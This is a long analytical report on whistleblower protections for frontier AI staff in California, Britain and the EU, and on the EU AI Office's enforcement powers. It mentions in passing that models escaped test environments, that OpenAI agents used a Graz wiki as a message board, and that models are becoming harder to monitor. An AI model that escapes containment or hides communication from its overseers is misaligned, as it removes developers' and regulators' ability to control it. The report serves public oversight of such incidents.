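LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. Under the California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing a suspected violation to "a government or law enforcement agency", to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. The section also bans retaliation based on the employer's belief that the employee has made or may make such a disclosure.

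California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an employee's report only if she has reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The EU AI Act is none of these, so the section wouldn't protect an engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office that her company had skipped a risk assessment required by Article 55 of the Act, however serious the breach.

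A lab employee in California has a better argument if the same facts also break an American law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code doesn't expressly limit "government agency" to American agencies, so she could argue that the AI Office is one. The company would reply that the section concerns American rules, so the legislature must have meant the agencies that enforce them. A court could easily agree with the company, so it would be unwise to risk a job on this argument without a lawyer's advice.

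Trade secrets cause another problem, because under subdivision (g) the section doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. Unreleased test scores may well be trade secrets, since they are valuable to rivals and companies guard them closely. The company could say it dismissed the engineer for leaking a secret, not for reporting a violation. A judge might hesitate to accept this if the engineer had gone confidentially to a California prosecutor, because applying the exception there would remove much of the section's protection. The judge would have less reason to hesitate if the engineer had sent the scores abroad.

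The section covers employees but not contractors, and it doesn't cover dangers unless they involve a violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's law is broader on both points, so a company's New York staff may have more protection than their Californian colleagues.

American courts have also developed their own limits on dismissal. According to LawAI, these typically at least bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. An engineer could argue that firing someone for helping a regulator prevent a disaster violates such a policy, even if the regulator is foreign. But results vary by state and depend heavily on the facts, so an engineer would find them hard to predict before reporting.

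### Who can report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, fills some of these gaps for AI companies. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, but the law applies even if the company never releases the model or puts it on any market. Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

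In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is almost a year old, and companies have since trained many larger models.

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whom it defines as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI expects this to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading might also cover much of the information security staff, because one kind of critical safety incident involves unauthorised access to a model. A narrow reading would cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The researcher who trains a model and sees its scores first may have none of these responsibilities, and so may not be covered.

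Earlier versions of the bill covered contractors, but late changes removed them, according to the California Assembly. The bill therefore leaves out many of the outside testers whom companies hire to check new models for dangerous abilities. The Directive would protect a tester who did the same job under an Irish contract.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a catastrophic risk from the company's activities that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The danger doesn't have to involve any breach of the law, which makes SB 53 broader than the Directive in this respect. But the California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. The company's activities must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

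- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that repeatedly escapes its test environment could meet this definition. A model that doubles the speed of AI research or proves famous theorems doesn't meet it for that reason alone. LawAI worries that the definition will discourage people from reporting, because an employee can rarely calculate the harm from a new kind of risk, and the wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths isn't enough. The single-incident rule also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people separately over several months.

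### Misleading statements and internal models

All employees, covered or not, can use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53. Violations include materially false or misleading statements by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it could be to apply this rule. METR judged that the public version understated how much the company's research had accelerated, so an employee who shared that view might have considered telling California's Attorney General. But the company would have had good answers, because its wording was literally true, research speed is not itself a catastrophic risk under the statute, and METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. An employee would have a much stronger case against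 a company that publicly denied that its model could help with biological weapons after its own tests had shown that it could.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to announce a capability jump. The developer has to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, so it can keep the jump private until then.

California's officials should, however, receive some information about internal models. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An employee who knows that the company has left its newest internal model out of the process can report a violation without proving that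 internal use counts as placing a model on the market. For a secret model that the company never releases, the employee may therefore have a clearer case in California than in Brussels.

The public won't see these summaries. Lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules late in the process, according to the California Assembly, and exempted them from public records requests. Because the summaries are of risk assessments, a company could describe its safeguards at length and say very little about the model's capabilities.

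### Recipients and remedies under SB 53

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. It doesn't list foreign regulators, so an engineer who reports a well-founded fear of catastrophe to the AI Office has no protection under these provisions, but would have it if they reported the same information to the Attorney General. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure either, even in an emergency.

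The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. This list does not include foreign governments, so the engineer can't count on a report in California reaching Brussels. From January 2027 the Attorney General will also publish an annual report on employees' disclosures, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, without trade secrets.

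Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the reporter monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director accused by the reporter doesn't receive that report. The channel could alert board members to a concern about a secret model that they would not otherwise have heard about.

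LawAI points out that companies can probably work out who wrote many of the reports sent through SB 53's anonymous channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to believe the report to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

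The remedies look strong for covered employees. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can block the dismissal while the case continues, and can award legal fees. SB 53's protections also lack the trade secret exception that weakens section 1102.5. A lawsuit for lost pay would deter a large company much more than the separate penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules.

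An engineer who reports to both California and the AI Office in Brussels may undermine the protection she gets from the Californian report. If the company finds out about both reports, it can say that it dismissed her for sending confidential information to a foreign authority, and that this was a legitimate, independent reason. She would answer that both reports concerned the same danger and that the company was really punishing her for raising it. The case would be difficult for either side. The risk to her is greatest if the report to Brussels contained details that the Californian one did not.

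In 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign broad non-disclosure agreements or lose shares they had already earned, then apologised and promised to remove the terms after the press reported them. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients it lists, but not contracts that stop them from writing to the AI Office. A court might still refuse to enforce such a contract on public policy grounds, but LawAI notes that an agreement can deter people even when they have some chance of defeating it.

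### Trade secrets, export controls and investors

American employees who disclose trade secrets can be fired, sued by the owner, and prosecuted. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity for some disclosures. LawAI quotes the condition that they be made in confidence, only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and to "a Federal, State, or local government official" or an attorney, a list that does not include officials in Brussels.

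An engineer has immunity for describing a secret result to an American lawyer in confidence while deciding what to do about a suspected violation. The lawyer might find an American law that the company has broken and an American official to tell, or help limit a planned report to facts that aren't secret. The immunity doesn't obviously extend to sending the same material to the AI Office afterwards. It removes liability for the disclosure but doesn't stop the company from dismissing the engineer.

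Sending trade secrets abroad could look worse than leaking them at home because it might count as economic espionage. This separate federal crime applies to people who take trade secrets knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government or one of its instruments. The European Commission doesn't obviously fit that description, and a prosecution over a good-faith safety report would be surprising. Still, a company's lawyers could mention the offence in a letter, which might frighten an employee who had not taken legal advice.

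US export controls can also restrict sending technical information abroad, including by uploading it to a website. A compute total, a date or a test score reveals almost nothing about how to build a model, and seems unlikely to be controlled technology. Sending source code, model weights or a detailed training method would be far riskier. Mainoo and Mukhi describe bills introduced in Congress in 2025 that would reward and protect people who report export control violations. These bills target the smuggling of AI chips and similar technology, and would not help an engineer whose own report broke the rules.

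AIWI suggests another source of protection, the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. US staff might qualify if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, and they don't automatically lose this protection by reporting to the AI Office. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the programme's main protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so staff would need to report there separately, even if their report to the AI Office is relevant to investors.

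A hidden capability jump does not fit securities law well, because companies usually mislead investors by hiding bad news, and a much better model is good news. Hiding it could still harm someone who sold shares just before the announcement. The argument is stronger if the company told investors its models were under control while internal tests showed that it could not contain them. An engineer with that evidence could report to the SEC first and then decide whether to tell the AI Office. Cross-border reporting has some precedent, since by AIWI's figures a fifth of the SEC's whistleblower rewards in 2021 went to people outside the United States.

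### Staff in London

The Directive doesn't protect London staff on British contracts, because the UK has left the EU. Safecall's *How Does the EU Whistleblowing Directive Affect UK-Based Multinationals?* explains that British companies that also employ people in the EU have duties under both the Directive and the British rules. A London laboratory with an office in Paris may therefore have two teams that work on the same model but have different rights.

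The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to Britain's main employment statute. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. Many contractors and agency workers count as workers.

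This law is more useful than California's for reports about the AI Act because it covers breaches of legal obligations under any country's law, so a breach of Article 55 qualifies. It also covers dangers to health or safety that involve no breach, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. A London researcher who finds that a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon can therefore make a qualifying disclosure even if the company has broken no rule. A report that a model is merely far ahead of its rivals doesn't qualify.

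Protection then depends on whom the worker tells. The conditions are lightest for telling the employer or a legal adviser. They are somewhat stricter for telling a "prescribed person", usually a British regulator or other public body that the government has listed for particular matters. Members of the House of Commons are also listed, for matters that the other bodies handle. A worker who tells a prescribed person must reasonably believe that the matter is one that person is listed for and that the information is substantially true.

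It is unclear which body on the British list of prescribed persons should receive a report about a frontier model. The AI Security Institute tests such models for the British government, but a 2025 statement by the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code of Practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, said it had no regulation to enforce. The Directive generally treats giving information to an elected official as public disclosure. In Britain, telling a member of Parliament can count as a report to a prescribed person, but only if the subject fits the list.

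Since the list is a British one, a report to the AI Office almost certainly has to meet the stricter conditions for telling anyone else. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. The worker must also have one of these reasons for going outside the usual routes:

- they have already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
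- they reasonably believe that the employer will retaliate if they tell it or a prescribed person;
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and they reasonably believe that the employer would conceal or destroy evidence if they told it.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, including who received it. A tribunal should find the AI Office a more reasonable choice than a newspaper, because it supervises the AI Act, employs specialists and promises confidentiality. If the failure is exceptionally serious, the law does not require any of the three reasons listed above, but the disclosure must still be reasonable.

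A London researcher who has already raised a missing safety test with a manager has a fairly good claim to protection if they then report it to the EU, while a San Francisco colleague who did the same could have none. A company can't use a non-disclosure agreement to prevent a disclosure that British law protects, and a tribunal can award uncapped compensation to a worker dismissed for making one. The protection doesn't apply if making the disclosure is a crime, as it could be if the information were an official secret.

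### The promise in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice appears to offer some protection to staff everywhere. Measure 8.3 mentions not retaliating against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. It also mentions telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making the policy easy to find, for example by posting it on the company's website.

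Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Non-retaliation is the last of seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture, in a list joined by "and/or". This is weaker than the commitment not to retaliate that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes among the things it says the Code expects of companies. The text leaves room for a company that retaliated once to make the unattractive argument that it had kept the promise as a whole, by pointing to its staff surveys, active internal channels and clear communication from the top.

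The measure is generous in other ways. It covers information about risks, so a person doesn't have to identify a breach. An employee could report that an internal model keeps trying to escape even if nobody is sure that the AI Act applies to it. The systemic risks must still come from the model, so a high mathematics score that indicates no danger isn't covered. The phrase "publishing or providing information" might even cover going public, although the whole phrase more naturally refers to information given to authorities.

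The measure has no territorial limit either. It refers to work done for the signatory, regardless of where the person did it or under which contract. An Anthropic or OpenAI engineer in San Francisco fits this description as well as one in Dublin. Meta's staff can't rely on the measure, because Meta has not signed the Code.

Enforcement is the main weakness. The Code is voluntary and gives employees no evident right to sue. The AI Office could ask a signatory to explain a dismissal, and could treat a pattern of retaliation as evidence that the company manages its risks badly. But retaliation against an American employee is not in itself a breach of Article 55, and the AI Office has no power to give anyone their job back. It might also find it hard to raise the case without confirming to the company that the employee had reported.

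A company's promise not to retaliate may carry more force if it appears in the company's own documents. An employee whose employer has published a clear non-retaliation policy could argue in an American court that the policy was part of the employment agreement. If a large developer puts the same promise in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, breaking it could count as a failure to follow the framework. California's Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the report that led to the dismissal had gone to Brussels. Before reporting anything, staff can read the policy and the framework to see whether either covers reports to foreign authorities or only to American ones.

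## Whether AI company staff would use the tool

A year after the whistleblower tool opened, the public doesn't know whether anyone has used it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no count of reports. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, found no published statistics in early 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have released any since.

The lack of a published count is weak evidence either way about whether staff use the tool. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain it, because a yearly total covering every company would identify almost nobody. *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, gives the number of new reports, how people sent them, what they were about and what level of action followed. The AI Office would have a better reason to withhold its total if it had received only two or three reports,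 since publishing such a small number could encourage a company to look for the source.

The office's enforcement work also doesn't show whether it has received tips. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's escapes after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. It could have done so without a whistleblower. An insider may still have told the office what to ask about, but the office would have good reason not to say so.

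The best available comparison is the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms. According to the Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025), that tool opened on 30 April 2024 and received 20 submissions by the end of the year, or about 2.5 a month. At that rate, the AI Office would have received about 30 reports by now.

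That is a very rough guess. The companies under the DMA employ well over a million people, but far fewer can see what a frontier model does before its release. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Karl Koch of AIWI put the number at probably a few thousand worldwide. If 3,000 people have that access, 30 reports would mean that one in a hundred had filed one, which seems high. But AI researchers may worry more about their employer's product than app store staff do.

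### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI surveyed staff at frontier AI companies in 2025, before the EU tool existed. It distributed a separate survey link for each company through its network, then added a public call for responses, and it collected no names. The survey was still open when Koch described these results to The Cognitive Revolution:

- About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.
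- None was confident that the government would understand or act on a report.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55% worked for a company that says it has an internal whistleblowing policy, but did not know that the policy existed.

Respondents strongly supported having one dedicated place to report. One wanted to be certain that using such a place would be "both authorized and appropriate", in a comment that AIWI published when the EU tool opened. The tool provides a dedicated place, but an engineer in San Francisco whose contract forbids such reports would still not be authorised to make one.

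These percentages may be very unreliable. Koch did not say how many people answered, so "none" could mean none of ten or none of two hundred. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI also campaigns for the changes its respondents supported. Because the survey was anonymous, it is hard to prove that every respondent worked where they said they did.

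The findings about awareness are more believable than those about distrust. If even people within reach of AIWI's network couldn't name a support organisation, their colleagues probably know less. Distrust of government may be overstated for the same reason that worry is. It may also have changed, because respondents answered before any regulator had a channel for AI staff and before the AI Office had enforcement powers.

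AIWI has since started a second survey, developed with Coventry University, and plans to publish a report. It says it will check for impostors by controlling how people reach the survey, asking questions that only lab staff could easily answer, and removing inconsistent responses. Those checks should make the results more reliable, though they won't make the respondents a random sample.

### Resignations and anonymous interviews

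On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. By the next day the post had 104 million views (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

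David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he explained his decision, arguing that OpenAI relies on trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

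Both men had held jobs where they could have learned things the AI Office would want to know. A pretraining researcher may be among the first to see a jump in capabilities, and someone who writes safety reports knows what the company left out of them. But the two men's public complaints were mainly about how the companies behave, not about hidden test results.

AIWI has collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders speaking out, and finds that anonymous disclosure through journalists is now far more common than named disclosure. Mills's two dozen sources on the unreleased models fit that pattern.

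All of these examples come from routes that the public can see. A successful confidential report to the AI Office would not appear in AIWI's collection, and Coxon or Robinson could have sent one as well as going public. The cases therefore show that insiders often go public, but not how often they report to the regulator.

### Why they might prefer the press

Robinson's complaint would be hard to enter on a form for reporting breaches of the AI Act. According to The News International's summary, he thinks the problem is OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule. Coxon's main charge, that the companies are racing to build superintelligence, doesn't describe a breach either. Both could have looked for a duty that a company had neglected and reported that, but this would have turned a broad warning into a narrow case about one model or document.

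They also seem to have wanted to persuade people. A confidential report might lead an official to ask for a missing risk assessment, whereas Coxon's post drew a public reply from one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers almost immediately. Private feedback after three months is a poor substitute for a public argument to someone who thinks superintelligence may be a year or two away.

American law gives these employees little reason to report to the AI Office rather than talk to a newspaper. In California, neither is clearly protected, so an engineer may as well choose the one that seems more likely to work. Some of AIWI's respondents thought that going to a journalist was the only thing they could do with important information.

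Insiders have gone to a regulator when they had a clear legal complaint. In 2024, the OpenAI staff behind the "Right to Warn" open letter also had lawyers write to the SEC. The lawyers argued that the company's exit agreements violated securities laws, according to LawAI. This suggests that an employee who knows of a skipped safety test is more likely to use the EU tool than one who has only seen a startling test score.

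Most people try to solve the problem inside the company first. AIWI found this in most of its cases, and outside reports usually followed when the internal attempt failed. About three-quarters of people who received SEC rewards had also tried internally first, according to the SEC report for 2021 that AIWI's *AI Companies* cites. Trying internally first delays any warning to the AI Office. It also weakens the tool's anonymity, because an engineer who complained to a manager in October will be an obvious suspect if the office asks about the same problem in November.

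People have lost their positions even for raising concerns internally. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He says OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme after he took his concerns about its safety work to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who also went to the board, later lost his job at OpenAI, and Koch counts his going to the board among the reasons. Koch also says it is unclear whether outside testers may use the companies' internal channels at all.

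### OpenAI's exit agreements and what replaced them

The best-documented deterrent is OpenAI's use, until 2024, of exit agreements that put departing employees' shares at risk. LawAI explains that the agreements required secrecy and would also have barred people from criticising OpenAI for life, even based on facts that were already public.

OpenAI has since removed the policy, as The Information confirms, and in October 2024 it published its internal whistleblowing rules, the Raising Concerns Policy. Robinson's essay is the kind of criticism that the old terms would have prohibited, so those terms are no longer an obstacle, but they may still affect how far staff trust the company's promises.

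Staff also have a more recent reason for caution. Bot Mutiny notes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The allegation doesn't show that they were whistleblowers, or that OpenAI treated them unfairly. But an employee thinking of sending test scores to Brussels will notice that the company investigates leaks and dismisses people for them.

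Most companies were slower than OpenAI to publish their whistleblowing policies. In a November 2025 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. AIWI compared OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral in 2025 and found that only OpenAI's policy was public. None of the six published outcomes, such as how many reports it received or how many reporters complained of retaliation.

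That comparison is now partly out of date, as The Information has since reported on newer policies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Attitudes still vary a lot between companies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter from one company, which it doesn't name, over AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

A published policy is useful only if staff understand it and dare to ask about it. Koch thinks OpenAI's policy reads well but contains risks that an employee could easily miss. One of AIWI's respondents felt uncomfortable even asking about their company's procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them. Managers at one company automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblower training, according to a former insider. If that is true, an employee could attract suspicion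 just by trying to learn the rules.

These policies also affect whether people hear about the EU tool. The Whistleblower Directive requires companies with internal channels in the EU to give staff clear information about reporting to outside authorities, including EU bodies where relevant, so an engineer in Dublin should learn about the AI Office from the company. The Directive does not require an American company to give an engineer in San Francisco the same information.

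### What a reward changes

The SEC has one of the world's best-known whistleblower programmes. A person whose information leads to sanctions above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide from the American law firm Debevoise. Koivula and Koch report that the programme has contributed to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010.

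| Programme | Reports | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office tool, since November 2025 | No published count | None |
| DMA tool, since April 2024 | 20 in 2024 | None |
| Commission's competition-law tool, since 2017 | About 100 a year, according to AI CERTs | None |
| SEC programme, since 2010 | About 25,000 in the 2024 financial year | 10% to 30% of sanctions above $1 million |

Two people sent more than half of the SEC's 2024 tips, so the large total overstates how many people reported. The SEC also covers fraud across American securities markets, so far more people could report to it than to the AI Office. The European Commission's own tools are closer comparisons, although little data on their use is available. The Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives no whistleblower count for 2025, so it is unclear whether use of the DMA tool grew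 after its first year.

Financial rewards matter in this industry because staff have so much money to lose. Suppose the Commission fined a company €50 million after a tip. Under the SEC's percentages, the reporter would receive between €5 million and €15 million, which might make up for lost shares and a career outside the leading labs. The AI Office would pay nothing. Even an SEC reward is uncertain, though, because a tip that leads to no large penalty earns nothing. Debevoise reports that the agency awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall.

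It is hard to know how much a reward would have influenced people like Coxon. Someone who resigns because they fear human extinction may not care much about a percentage of a fine. A reward could matter more to a colleague who is moderately worried, has a family to support and would otherwise keep quiet.

Rewards can also affect where people take their information. Koch recalls that the SEC has refused rewards to people who went public first, on the grounds that their information was no longer new. That gives an insider a reason to approach the regulator before a journalist, and the EU tool offers no such incentive.

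Americans might still report to the AI Office without being paid. The SEC has given awards to foreign whistleblowers, so distance alone doesn't stop people from approaching another country's regulator. AIWI thinks that, besides money, people choose a regulator for confidentiality, expertise and trust that it will act. The AI Office can offer the first two now, but it has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so insiders have had little chance to see whether it acts on reports.

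## What the AI Office can do with a report and who learns of it

An insider's report can give the AI Office a reason to use the powers that the European Commission has held over GPAI providers since 2 August 2026, and a much better idea of where to use them. It doesn't oblige the Office to investigate.

### From a report to a fine

The powers are in four articles of the AI Act, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) presents side by side. The last column shows what an insider can contribute.

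| Article | What the Commission can do | What an insider's report can add |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a company | Which model, test and date to ask about |
| 92 | Test a model, or have experts test it, and demand access to it | Which version to test, and for what |
| 93 | Require a company to meet its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Evidence of how serious the problem is |
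| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Evidence that the company acted deliberately or negligently |

The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because the Commission has to show intention or negligence, an email in which a manager decides to skip a test could matter as much as the missing test.

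The request for information is probably the AI Office's most useful power when a report concerns a hidden capability. An insider might report that on 10 December a new version of a model completed 80% of the tasks in a hacking test with its safeguards off. Officials could then ask for every hacking test that the company ran on that model in December, including those without safeguards. If they had never heard of the test, they could only ask for all relevant results, and the company would decide what was relevant.

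The officials can also check the company's answer, and a reply that left out the test of 10 December could itself lead to a fine. They would still need evidence that the test took place, such as a dated document, because the company can dispute an anonymous claim.

The company might instead answer truthfully, in which case the AI Office would know about the capability but might find no breach and take no further action. Or the company might refuse to answer, arguing that the model is unreleased and outside the Act. Article 91 covers information that the Commission needs to assess compliance, so officials would have a stronger legal basis if they asked about a duty that clearly applies, for instance whether the forecasts in the company's risk framework are still accurate.

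Article 92 is the only one of the four that lets officials measure a capability for themselves. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, detailed rules on access to models and the choice of outside experts took effect on 10 August 2026. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules allowed the Commission to require access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the infrastructure it runs on. Even with such access, officials could test only the version that the company sells, unless someone tells them that a stronger one exists.

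The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that anyone in the EU has tested the stronger unreleased models that Mills's sources describe. An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify their compute use and test results.

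Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so an insider's report can't lead straight to such an order. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the company first, and if the company offers commitments, it can make them binding. On 11 September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But a recall removes a model from the market, so it would achieve little against a model that only the company's own staff use.

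According to The Next Web, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when these powers took effect, but the Commission had told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget (Soares).

### The first requests for information

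The AI Office first used Article 91 on 24 August 2026, in a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, found it less simple than the title suggests. In EU competition law, a company can be penalised for answering a "simple" request falsely, but not for failing to answer. The AI Office's procedure seems similar. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too.

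Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the safety requests covered:

- how companies protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

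In October, Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. The topics she described publicly did not include how capable the companies' unreleased models are. An insider's report could give the AI Office a reason to ask about this.

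It is less clear who received the August requests. Virkkunen named no companies at the time, but said that some developers of the most advanced models had received one and that others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that she had named OpenAI, Anthropic and, without identifying them, several Chinese companies as recipients. Stanciuc dates the requests about the summer's escapes to October, so the AI Office may well have left OpenAI and Anthropic out of the August round.

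Neither Constantin nor Bot Mutiny explains why the AI Office found it insufficient that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the escapes, but the questions that followed suggest what the documents lacked. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, none of which a full description of one break-in might cover.

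The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Of the publicly known questions, this one comes closest to asking about a hidden capability. The source of those reports is unclear, and nothing published links this question, or any of the requests, to an insider. As far as is known, the companies' own disclosures prompted the October requests, and the Commission sent the copyright requests to companies because they had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

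An insider could have helped with a smaller incident. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Cornelißen points out that the Act requires such reports without undue delay, and cites an article saying that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The AI Office knows that date but may not know when OpenAI found out about the incident, which an employee who attended the first internal meeting about it could tell the Office.

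### Who learns about the capability

The AI Office may learn of a capability jump without the public knowing, because Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. They must protect trade secrets and confidential business information in particular, as well as investigations and public security. An unreleased test score is probably confidential business information, and protecting an ongoing investigation is a second reason to keep it secret.

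The exceptions to the confidentiality duty permit disclosure but do not require it. The Commission may still issue warnings, so it could tell the public that a model is dangerous, probably without giving the score. EU trade secrets law also allows for disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it, so a British or American agency might learn of a capability jump before the European press does.

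The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, as long as this doesn't reveal trade secrets. The list shows that a model is in the most capable class, but not how much better it is than its rivals.

Formal decisions may reveal more. The Commission generally announces large fines, as when it said it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (Soares). But a fine comes at the end of a case, and in a decision about a missing test result, the Commission could describe the breach without publishing the result. A journalist can request the underlying documents under the EU's law on public access, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. People who fear an imminent loss of control over AI would say there is, but the Commission, or perhaps a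 court, would have to agree before the documents were released.

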